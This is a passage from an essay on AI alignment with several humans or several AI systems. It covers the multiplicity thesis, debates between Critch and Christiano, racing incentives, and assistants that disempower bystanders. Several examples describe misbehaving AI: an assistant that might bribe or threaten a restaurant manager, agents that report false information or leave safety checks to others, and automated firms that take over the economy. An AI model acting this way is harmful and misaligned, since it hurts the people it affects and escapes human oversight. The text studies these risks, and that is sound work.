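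However, the unread messages show that obstructed communication is already a practical problem. Even an open channel does not solve everything. In the shared-budget task, being able to send messages raised Opus 5's teams from 7 to 30 per cent of the best possible result, but the coordinator reached 64 per cent, so messaging closed only about 40 per cent of the gap to the coordinator. In the clinic, where teams that could not send messages could still read shared patient notes, Opus 5's teams did better without messages (81.0 per cent) than with them (69.5 per cent) on the same runs.

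The shared computer is a clearer counterexample. Suppose Ana's and Ben's AIs can talk as much as they like, know all the payoffs and never lie. On a single day, both would still book greedily. Neither could promise to book modestly unless something bound it to keep the promise. A coordinator wouldn't have this problem, because it would make both bookings itself. Two AIs that Ana owned and scored on her total wouldn't have it either. The problem arises only when the owners have different interests and each controls a separate AI, and better communication doesn't remove it.

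A defender of the comment could answer that the two AIs only need an enforceable agreement, which people already know how to make. This is often true within a company or under a single legal system. But Critch and Krueger expect trouble where interactions between people and machines cross the boundaries of property or states, and think solutions may then require more than combining methods for people to deal with people and for machines to deal with machines.

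A setting with several principals differs from one with a single principal mainly because it lacks a shared authority. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that work for different people or organisations, counts a session as having several principals only if none of them has authority over the others' agents. If two principals' agents disagree, nobody can simply decide between them. The agents may also follow different safety policies, and some may have reasons to report false information. The protocol therefore requires a record of who decided what that every principal can check independently.

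All the remedies in *Worse Together* needed someone who could appoint a lead, instruct every agent or change the ordering platform. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that shared workspaces may have no lead and no common guidance. A clinic can tell all its agents to put urgent patients first, but two companies negotiating a contract have no common manager to instruct both agents.

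## How one setting turns into another

A deployment can move from one setting to another. A company's scheduling assistant may begin with one manager, gain a second when another department starts paying for it, and then have to deal with a supplier's assistant. Critch and Krueger expect powerful AI systems to move away from the base case in this way, and call this the *multiplicity thesis*.

### The multiplicity thesis

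The argument has six premises:

1. Somebody finds a way for one party to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system.
2. Outsiders want to own the system or share control of it, because it can have such a large effect.
3. Its makers may fall out over how to use it, now that the stakes are higher.
4. Its makers can earn money by copying it and selling the copies.
5. Rival research groups see what it can do and have intellectual and commercial reasons to build their own.
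6. At least some of these people get what they want.

Pressure from outsiders and quarrels among the makers lead to one AI serving many people. Sales and imitation lead to many AIs serving many people. None of the premises leads to many AIs serving one person, but to get there the owner of an AI only has to run more copies for her own use.

The sixth premise isn't in the original. Critch and Krueger claim only that the incentives will probably exist. Secrecy, cost or law could still keep those incentives from having an effect.

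Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gives more reasons to expect AI makers to sell their technology. Selling brings in money and information from customers, and hoarding looks antisocial. Sales also show the public what the technology can do, which smooths the transition, and politicians will be happier if the makers share it. Critch admits that this forecast could be wrong. For example, a trading firm whose AI predicts share prices would lose its advantage by selling copies to other traders.

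Copies also don't change the setting unless one customer's copy affects another customer's outcome, for instance by bidding against it in an auction.

### What has happened since 2020

Outsiders have sought a share of control, as the thesis predicts. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and in 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, which sets rules for companies selling AI there. But a regulator that sets limits is a principal only if the system acts on its behalf.

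Makers have fallen out too, though not always with the predicted result. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. This created a second developer, and so led towards many AIs, rather than giving OpenAI's system more principals. The events of November 2023 fit the prediction better. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. For those few days, it was unclear who could speak for the company as a single principal.

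Companies have sold AI widely, but they usually sell only access to it. OpenAI runs its models for its customers and keeps authority over what the models may do, so it remains a principal alongside the business and the user. A developer gives up much more control when it publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, retrain it and remove its rules, and the developer can't recall the copies. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published the weights of some of their models.

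Imitation is the best-supported step. The ten models in the earlier table for Muses-Bench, the test with several users, came from eight developers, and the four with the highest averages came from four different companies. At least three of the ten, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1, have public weights. These three scored well below the leaders, but they are older or small models, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the best open models would do.

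There is less evidence about personal agents. The experiments that gave each user a separate agent simulated the users, so they can't show how often such agents meet in ordinary life. The pricing algorithms at German petrol stations are a better-documented case of many AIs serving many people, and they came into use three years before Critch and Krueger's survey.

Events have therefore not followed the order in the thesis, in which multiplicity comes soon after effective delegation. Developers sold and copied systems while delegation was still unreliable, so the problems of the other settings have arisen before anyone has solved the base case.

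### From many back to fewer

Mergers can turn a setting with many principals or many AI systems back into one with fewer. In 2023 Google combined its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, which then developed the Gemini models together. But a merger reduces the number of principals only if the new organisation can settle its disagreements, and it reduces the number of systems only if somebody retires one or closely integrates them.

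Sharing a platform changes the setting only in some cases. When a team replaces its members' separate assistants with one coordinator, it moves to one AI serving many people. When a thousand businesses build on the same model, there are still many AI systems, because each business's copy works separately.

The most ambitious proposal is for rivals to jointly control a powerful system, so that they have less reason to race. Critch and Krueger worry that developers in a race will take resources away from safety and skimp on security, which is hard to do well in a hurry. A losing military group might even deploy its system in a desperate attempt to defeat its competitors.

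Here is an example, with made-up numbers, of how sharing could help. Suppose two companies are building the same kind of system, and the first to finish gets a prize worth 100. Each can be careful or hurry. If both choose the same approach, each has an even chance of finishing first, but a company that hurries against a careful rival finishes first 80 per cent of the time. A disaster would cost each company 200. The probability of a disaster is 2 per cent if both are careful, 10 per cent if one hurries and 20 per cent if both do. The table gives one company's average payoff.

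| | Rival careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all: careful** | 46 | 0 |
| **Winner takes all: hurry** | 60 | 10 |
| **Equal shares: careful** | 46 | 30 |
| **Equal shares: hurry** | 30 | 10 |

If the winner takes everything, each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and get 10. If they split the prize equally whoever finishes first, each does better by being careful, and both get 46. Sharing only part of the prize can also be enough. If the winner kept half and they split the rest, hurrying against a careful rival would be worth 45, slightly less than the 46 each gets when both are careful.

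This works only if both companies trust the agreement and no third company is racing outside it. Sharing also has to be technically possible. Critch and Krueger suggest designing systems that take in the beliefs and values of several users, so that a rival can have a say without building its own system. They warn that cooperation between competitors may conflict with antitrust law, and that institutions that work together can interfere with each other's operations in unexpected ways. With more overseers, each may also leave a danger for the others to deal with, much as the coding agents left safety to their colleagues.

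Disputes over control could prevent a useful system from being built. Critch and Krueger give the example of a system that monitors factories around the world for signs that someone could easily make a destructive technology. Many countries would demand a part in running such a powerful system, and if they couldn't agree, it might never be built.

In a comment on Critch's post, Daniel Filan argued that letting more people make demands of AI companies probably helps prevent extinction, because nearly everyone wants to survive and outsiders may judge a company's technology with less bias. But he thought how such governance works deserves more attention than how many people take part.

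### Can people coordinate by ordinary means?

If the world is heading for many AIs serving many people, researchers have to decide whether to prepare for it now. Critch and Krueger describe two opposing views on this question.

On the optimistic view, people can coordinate their use of powerful AI through treaties, standards and other ordinary means, so there is no urgent need for new technical methods. For example, scientists discovered in 1973 that CFCs, a group of industrial chemicals, damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 countries signed the Montreal Protocol to ban CFC production. Similarly, the engineers who maintain the internet's basic protocols agree on common standards without a formal hierarchy.

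On the pessimistic view, people may fail to coordinate unless researchers have prepared technical methods in advance. Critch and Krueger cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms contributed to one of the most dramatic collapses in stock market history. They also cite the First World War, in which commanders' tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun, with great loss of life.

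Neither side's examples are decisive. AI systems would probably become more capable while diplomats were negotiating, which CFCs did not. Share prices largely recovered on the afternoon of the flash crash, and US regulators then used ordinary coordination to introduce automatic pauses in trading, although this came after the damage.

A thought experiment in the survey helps locate the disagreement. In it, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster ten years from now than today. This might greatly speed up science and diplomacy, but it might also speed up pollution and struggles for power. To someone thinking that fast, the fourteen years before the Montreal Protocol would feel like 14,000. If the diplomats thought that fast too, and nothing else held them up, they could do fourteen years' work in about five days. So a lot depends on whether the institutions that have to respond speed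 up too.

Critch and Krueger don't predict which view will prove right. As a precaution, they think it is wise to work out in technical detail what problems many AIs serving many people might cause, and how to solve them, before the world becomes unstable enough to need the solutions. They consider pessimism most useful when it leads people to prevent the outcome they fear. Their argument is a good reason to do some of this work early, but it doesn't settle how much to do or what other work to give up for it.

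### Is it enough to align each AI with its user?

Critch took a stronger position later in 2020, arguing that progress on the base case is inadequate for *existential safety*, or preventing AI from posing risks at least as bad as human extinction. Critch expects that once companies can align powerful systems with individual customers, they will sell them widely. Society will then become much harder to understand, and events will move too fast for people to monitor. Algorithms will have to help govern other algorithms, but nobody yet knows how to design algorithms that can do this. Critch thinks it would be a terrible idea to leave that design to future AI systems, because people would be less able to check whether the answers were reasonable.

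Large numbers also raise the standard that each system has to meet. Critch calculates that to be even 55 per cent sure that a million AI operations will all avoid some disaster, we need to be about 99.99994 per cent sure of each one on average. If the operations are independent and equally risky, the required probability $p$ satisfies

$$p^{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.55.$$

Copies of one model may not be independent. In the extreme case, they are either all safe or all dangerous, so being 55 per cent sure that one is safe means being 55 per cent sure that they all are. The confidence required in each copy is then much lower than if they were independent, but any failure would affect every copy.

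Critch goes further and calls alignment research generally unhelpful to existential safety, because it lets companies deploy powerful systems sooner and so leaves less time to agree on treaties. The post scores research areas by how much new work in them would help. These are the ones that involve people, with scores that Critch describes as entirely subjective:

| Research area | Simplest setting where it applies | Score out of 10 |
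|---|---|---|
| Learning people's preferences | One person, one AI | 1 |
| Avoiding side effects | One person, one AI | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | One person, one AI | 6 |
| Making AI reasoning understandable | One person, one AI | 8 |
| Fairness | One AI serving many people | 6 |
| Algorithms for group decisions | One AI serving many people | 7 |
| Accountability | Many AIs serving many people | 8 |

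Understandable AI, which belongs to the base case, gets one of the two highest scores, partly because Critch thinks it could help rival institutions and countries trust each other enough to cooperate. Learning preferences scores lowest, largely because companies already have commercial reasons to work on it. So Critch objects mainly to research that speeds up deployment without helping society govern the result, and much less to the base case itself.

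In the comments, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human preferences, questioned both claims. On deployment, he and Critch discussed the related field of robustness, which tries to keep systems reliable when conditions change. Critch roughly assumed that a company releases a product as soon as it reaches a set level of reliability, such as 90 per cent. Better research then brings the release forward without making the released product more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. If they release a product when its combined score is high enough, progress on reliability gives the public a slower but more reliable product. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that it is roughly right to treat it as the only factor. Neither cited data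 on how companies decide.

Christiano's main reply was that if somebody solves the base case, there are "default" ways to handle many AIs and many people. The same techniques can align an AI with an organisation, so people can still form companies and governments, which can then use AI. AIs that represent individuals can also take part in existing institutions such as markets and democracies. For example, Ana and Ben could set up a company that owns the computer and gives one AI its instructions, or their two AIs could sign an enforceable contract to book modestly. Christiano agreed that serious problems would remain and considered improving institutions one of the most important things anyone could do. But he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it, and asked which of the remaining risks technical research could reduce.

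Another commenter, Sammy Martin, replied that it was too early to assume that AI systems will need only the kinds of governance that people already need. Experiments might show that AI systems coordinate in some damaging way that a specific new rule might prevent.

Critch later replied to Christiano that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual power doesn't automatically make society healthier, and may bring a destructive outcome closer. An AI also has to fit into society, which means other people can see both how it works and that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise they will fight over what it is doing and compete harder with its owner. In the shared computer example, more loyal AIs would only make Ana's and Ben's greedy bookings more dependable.

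Critch also thought an existential catastrophe was more likely to come from other problems than from individual systems misaligned with their users or makers. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch's 2021 follow-up, describes ways AI could lead to human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. Critch and Krueger had already described one, in which automated companies take over finance and manufacturing, then mining and forestry, until they can trade entirely among themselves. People then have nothing the companies need, and so no bargaining power to stop them from using up resources or polluting the planet.

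One objection to stories like this is that an automated company aligned with its shareholders would still spend its profits on what they want. Critch answered that companies that aim only to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those that also have other aims. The strength of this tendency will depend on whether laws and taxes can restrain the companies that only seek growth.

Existing institutions have a mixed record with automated systems. Regulators could respond quickly to the flash crash because everybody saw it. The higher margins at German petrol stations were harder to notice, and competition law deals mainly with agreements between firms, while the pricing algorithms may have raised margins without any agreement. Christiano's defaults are therefore more convincing for sudden, visible failures than for gradual ones that nobody clearly agreed to.

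They also depend on the base case. An AI that misunderstands Ana can't represent her well in a market or a vote, however good the institution is. Companies already sell imperfectly aligned systems to many people at once, so his approach needs better methods of learning what each person wants. Critch scored that research lowest.

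## Other ways to classify, and what counting leaves out

*Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025) uses an example to argue that alignment has several dimensions. Peter asks his AI assistant, Adam, to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant for their anniversary, and later finds emails confirming the booking. Adam may simply have asked for a table, but it may also have bribed the staff or threatened the shift manager.

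In the grid, all three versions count as one person and one AI. If Peter doesn't mind threats, Adam can make them and still be perfectly aligned by the standard of the base case. The shift manager isn't counted, because Adam affects her without acting on her behalf, but other classifications do include her.

### How, for whom and by what standard

Baum asks about the scope, constituency and aim of any claim that an AI is aligned. The *scope* is either the outcome (Peter has his table) or the execution (how Adam got it). The *constituency* is whoever judges it, either an individual such as Peter or a collective such as the public. The *aim* is the kind of standard they apply, such as safety, ethics, law or the user's intent. If Peter approves of the threat, Adam is aligned with him in both outcome and execution, but its execution fails the public's ethical standard.

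The aims can conflict even if nobody disagrees about ethics. In another of Baum's stories, philosophers discover the correct moral theory and engineers build it into every robot. The Jones family send their robot out for the weekly shopping and it never comes back, because the theory ranks helping the world's poorest above running errands for well-off people. Conversely, Baum counts a program that terrorists use to attack targets such as power stations as safe if it never malfunctions. This is an odd use of "safe", but it lets engineers ask whether a system works as intended without deciding whether the intention is good.

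The public can judge a robot that has only one owner, so a collective constituency is different from several principals. Baum's scheme therefore separates some cases that the grid puts together. Unlike the grid, it has no dimension for the number of AI systems, so its labels would stay the same if a rival diner's assistant were bidding against Adam for the same table.

### The operator and everyone else

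Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, use a simpler division. An AI has *direct alignment* if it pursues the goals of whoever operates it, and *social alignment* if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommender to keep people on a social network, and it makes users more politically polarised. If Mark doesn't care, only social alignment has failed. If he is dismayed, direct alignment has failed too, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The software and the number of people are the same in both cases.

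To judge social alignment, we need to know what society wants. Korinek and Balwit start from an ideal in which society ranks every option and operates the AI. Social alignment is then direct alignment with society as the operator. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under mild conditions, only a dictatorship can always turn people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a *partial ordering*, which ranks two options only where people generally agree. An AI violates social alignment if its choices contradict that ordering.

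This requirement is weaker than it may sound. If only unanimous preferences count, it amounts to Pareto efficiency, so the AI that serves only Ana, giving her 9 and Ben 1, would not be socially misaligned. The requirement protects Ben only if people have already agreed on a rule, such as fair access for everyone to a shared machine.

By this standard, Adam's threat is a clear failure because nearly everyone condemns threats, but taking the last table from another couple is not. Similarly, Korinek and Balwit count two competing companies' AIs as socially aligned even though each harms the other company, if the AIs obey the law and the competition benefits consumers. Korinek and Balwit also expect less agreement in larger groups, so a company may have settled many questions that a country or the world has not. New abilities can create harms that no rule covers yet. For instance, there was little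 need for laws against watching everybody when surveillance took a lot of labour.

A commenter on Critch's 2020 post made a similar distinction between *atomic alignment*, the ability to align one AI with one user, and *social alignment*, the ability to align all AI systems, taken together, with society. Korinek and Balwit apply "social" to one system at a time, whereas the commenter applies it to all systems together. For example, a chatbot breaks no social norm by sending one driver down a side street, but a thousand such answers can still cause a traffic jam.

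The commenter used the distinction to describe three futures. If atomic alignment lags behind AI's abilities, powerful AI serves nobody. If only social alignment lags, AI serves a minority who gain absolute power, or rival factions go to war. If both keep up, everyone benefits. A familiar point is that firms and governments can use aligned AI too. One reply was that somebody would still have to combine everyone's wishes, and that if there were only a few such AIs, anyone who took control of the channel for instructing them would have enormous power.

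This scheme is useful for thinking about the order in which researchers should solve problems, but it covers only two corners of the grid. It leaves out a team of agents that serves one person and a single AI that serves a family.

### If everyone affected is a principal

LaCroix's broad definition of a principal includes the shift manager. It covers *shareholders*, meaning everyone who builds, deploys, regulates or uses a system, and *stakeholders*, meaning everyone the system affects. Alignment is then always a matter of degree and relative to a particular principal. Adam is well aligned relative to Peter and badly aligned relative to the manager, and there is no further fact about whether it is aligned overall. Almost every deployment has several principals in this sense, so the grid's top row is nearly empty.

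The advantage is that the analysis leaves nobody out. But LaCroix also defines the alignment problem as one that arises when a principal delegates a task, and the shift manager hasn't delegated anything. She can't instruct Adam or switch it off. A designer has to decide whose instructions count, and so needs a word for the people the system works for. If "principal" covers everyone, the designer will need a different word.

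LaCroix also proposes a *scaling hypothesis*, that alignment gets harder as a system becomes more general, spreads to more uses and affects a wider variety of people. His example of an easy case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its task is narrow, and few people have conflicting stakes in it. One of his hard cases is predictive policing. Software meant to help reduce crime learns from past arrests, which depend on where officers patrolled. It sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, they make more arrests there, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction. This software is also narrow, so a narrow task alone doesn't make alignment easy.

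### Settings with no human

Critch extended the grid in the other direction, adding a row with no humans. Three of the ten research areas in the 2020 post don't need a person at all:

| Research area | Simplest setting | Help in preventing extinction | Educational value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changing conditions | No human, one AI | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Agent foundations | No human, one AI | 3/10 | 8/10 |
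| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | No human, many AIs | 2/10 | 6/10 |

Agent foundations is the study of what an agent is and how it should decide. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several systems by trial and error as they interact. The "no human" label means a researcher can state the problem without mentioning a person, even if the problem could hurt someone. For example, a robot that learned to walk on dry floors and falls on wet ones hasn't misunderstood anybody's wishes. The original grid puts this failure in the same cell as that of a robot that brings tea when someone asked for coffee, and Critch's extra row separates them.

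The low scores in the third column reflect how Critch expects people to use the research. Critch expects methods for training many agents to mostly help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, and warns that they may teach machines to cooperate in ways that exclude people. Agent foundations has the highest educational score of all ten areas because Critch thinks it does the most to question the assumptions behind other safety work.

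A setting could also lack a human principal in a more literal sense. Critch and Krueger observe that some machines, such as the internet, have no owner, which makes them hard to shut down legitimately. Rauba and colleagues consider language models that act as principals over other models. As long as a person is at the top of the chain, the setting counts as many AIs serving one person. If that person dies or forgets about the models and they keep working, the setting doesn't fit any cell in the original grid.

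### People an AI affects but does not serve

A manager's scheduling assistant may keep reserving scarce meeting rooms until the rest of the team can't find one. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of harm in simulations on a grid. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal, and when either reaches theirs, a new one appears elsewhere. Boxes can block their way, and an assistant moves boxes to help the user.

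The assistant doesn't know anyone's goals. It learns to maximise the user's *empowerment*, which is roughly how much her actions affect what happens next. From a state $s$, it is

$$E(s) = I(A_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s),$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that a person's next $H$ actions give about the state $S_H$ that follows them. If the bystander is equally likely to make any of four moves, and each leads to a different square, his empowerment over one step is 2 bits. If boxes hem him in so that he stays put whatever he tries, it is 0.

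Yang and colleagues say that an assistant *disempowers* the bystander if his total empowerment over the whole run is lower than it would have been with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. This happened in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. They also proved that it must happen, even if nobody intends the harm, when the bystander loses more from actions that help the user at his expense than he gains from the assistant's other actions.

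The percentages show how often the bystander lost influence but not how much, since the definition counts any loss. The simulated bystanders also never adapted, whereas a real colleague might start booking rooms earlier or complain. The most useful results are that the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in identical layouts, and that more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Designers therefore have some control over how often bystanders lose influence.

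One option would be to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective with some weight $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0, he doesn't count, and if it is 1, he counts as much as the user. The designer then has to choose $\lambda$, which is the same problem as choosing weights for Ana and Ben when they share an AI. So a bystander in the base case can raise the main question of the cell with several people and one AI.

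Critch lists research on avoiding side effects under one person and one AI, but divides side effects into *accidents*, which harm the system's own principals, and *externalities*, which harm other people. An externality is unilateral if one system causes it alone, and multilateral if it results from an interaction with another system or person. In 2020 most of the research was about accidents. Critch thought externalities were more important and multilateral ones the hardest to avoid, partly because laws work best when one party is responsible for the harm. So a problem may be simplest with one person and one AI but hardest in another setting.

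Even harm caused by one agent can be hard to trace. A bad order from a company's purchasing agent can affect the seller, a rival firm and the workers who use the product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the order may have several causes, including the seller's web page, the model that followed it and the company's decision to let the agent buy things.

The people affected may also have no way to object. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, most of them research papers. They found clear evidence of records of the agents' actions in 37 documents, of ways to recover from a wrong action in 2, and of a way for people to challenge an action in only 1. The sample wasn't representative, and companies may have unpublished procedures, but a passenger whose trip someone else's agent cancelled can't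 use a procedure she can't find.

*We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) suggests starting with a simple rule that an agent should not do anything that would be illegal for its user. This would stop Adam from threatening the manager, but it wouldn't stop the scheduling assistant, because reserving meeting rooms is legal. A rule also shouldn't forbid all harm to bystanders. Baum imagines a household robot that shoves a man aside, at the risk of breaking his rib, to save a child from a bus.

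### Conflict and power

Two flatmates might share an AI that divides the chores, and a landlord and a tenant might share one that sets the rent. Both are cases of one AI serving many people. If one flatmate hates cooking and the other hates cleaning, a good division of the chores benefits both. But every extra euro for the landlord is one less for the tenant, so every rent that both would accept is Pareto-efficient. Requiring Pareto efficiency rules out many bad divisions of the chores but none of these rents.

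*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers a way to measure such conflicts when a system learns from several people. Let $U_m$ be person $m$'s payoff, $\hat\theta$ what the system learns from everyone, and $\hat\theta_{-n}$ what it learns if it leaves out person $n$. The effect of $n$'s participation on $m$ is

$$\Gamma_{n,m} = U_m(\hat\theta) - U_m(\hat\theta_{-n}).$$

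Suppose a heating assistant averages the temperatures requested by Maya (18 degrees), Tom (21) and their lodger (20), and each person loses a point for every degree the house is from their favourite. The house is at 19 degrees without Tom's request and about 19.7 with it, so his participation leaves Maya 0.67 points worse off and the lodger 0.67 better off. The number of principals is three whether Tom helps or harms the others, but comparing their points with and without him shows that he is a rival to Maya and an ally to the lodger.

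Principals can also differ in power. Sometimes this is explicit, as when OpenAI ranks itself above businesses and businesses above users, but often it isn't. For example, the landlord may have chosen the AI and be the only one who can read its records. LaCroix treats much of this inequality as unequal information, since developers and companies can inspect a system and the people it affects usually can't. Better information would help, but a tenant with nowhere else to live would still have to accept the rent, even if she could inspect the system herself.

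Authority can even change the number of principals. Under the definition in *MPAC*, a company whose 500 employees each have an agent can count as one principal, however much the employees disagree, because every agent is ultimately accountable to the company.

Agreement about goals doesn't remove every conflict. In an example from *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025), all the agents in a relief operation share the goal of delivering aid effectively, but must still negotiate over airspace, routes and supplies under time pressure.

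Conversely, the same problem can appear in different cells. Korinek and Balwit describe a man who tells his phone late one evening to "call Jon". He means his brother, who is saved in his contacts as Jonathan, but the phone calls and wakes his boss. The same mistake could happen if his whole family shared the assistant, or if one assistant passed the request to another. Similarly, when Ana scored her two AIs separately, they fell into the same prisoner's dilemma as her AI and Ben's did when they worked for different people.

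### Is there ever just one person and one AI?

One objection to the grid is that its simplest cell, one person with one AI system, is empty. As *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes, an agent usually serves a developer, the organisation that deploys it, an operator and a user, any of whom may disagree. Somebody who runs a published model on her own computer avoids most of these conflicts, but her agent can still harm other people.

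The usual reply is that the base case is an idealisation. Critch thinks the field pays it too much attention but still calls it "a good first step" towards the setting with many people and many systems. It is also hard enough to be worth studying on its own. If a phone can't tell which Jon its owner means, there is little point in asking how it should weigh the owner's wishes against those of the owner's boss.

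An idealisation works well if what it leaves out makes little difference to the answer. For example, the right answer to the nurse's question about her pay is the same whether or not we count the other principals, so the base case is adequate for questions like hers.

It works badly for deciding whether a deployment is good. An engineer who ignores friction can usually estimate the error and correct for it later, but ignoring a bystander may cause an error that grows as the assistant improves, because a better assistant can find more ways to help its user that harm the bystander. The simulations suggest that this isn't inevitable, but preventing it requires an objective that somebody has checked for its effects on other people. Testing only whether the user is satisfied would not reveal the problem.

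### Five deployments

The table applies each scheme to five real deployments: AlphaFold; predictive policing; Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which pranksters taught to make racist comments; Symphony, a tool that runs coding agents on long tasks in separate workspaces; and the pricing algorithms at German petrol stations. Critch's extended grid gives the same results as the original because each deployment has at least one human principal. Many placements are judgement calls. For example, a police department counts as one principal here only if it has settled what it wants from the software.

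| Deployment | Grid | Direct and social alignment | Aim, scope and constituency most in question | Atomic or social alignment | Relative principals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, used by one biologist | One person, one AI | Mainly direct: are the predictions accurate? | User's intent, outcome, individual | Atomic | Few principals, with an objective that is easy to state |
| Predictive policing in one department | One person, one AI | Both fail if the department wants less crime and gets more arrests | Ethics, outcome, collective | Atomic, but the main harm falls on people other than the user | Police and residents in conflict, with arrests a poor measure of crime |
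| Tay | One AI serving many people | Both failed: neither Microsoft nor the public wanted racist comments | Ethics, execution, collective | Neither: one system with many users | Microsoft, the pranksters and the people they insulted |
| Symphony, used by one company | Many AIs serving one person | Mainly direct: does the combined code do what the company wants? | User's intent, outcome, individual | Neither: many systems with one user | Mainly information, since the company can't watch every step |
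| Petrol pricing algorithms | Many AIs serving many people | Direct succeeded for the owners; social failed if society ranks lower prices above higher margins | Law and ethics, outcome, collective | Atomic succeeded, social in doubt | Station owners gained at drivers' expense |
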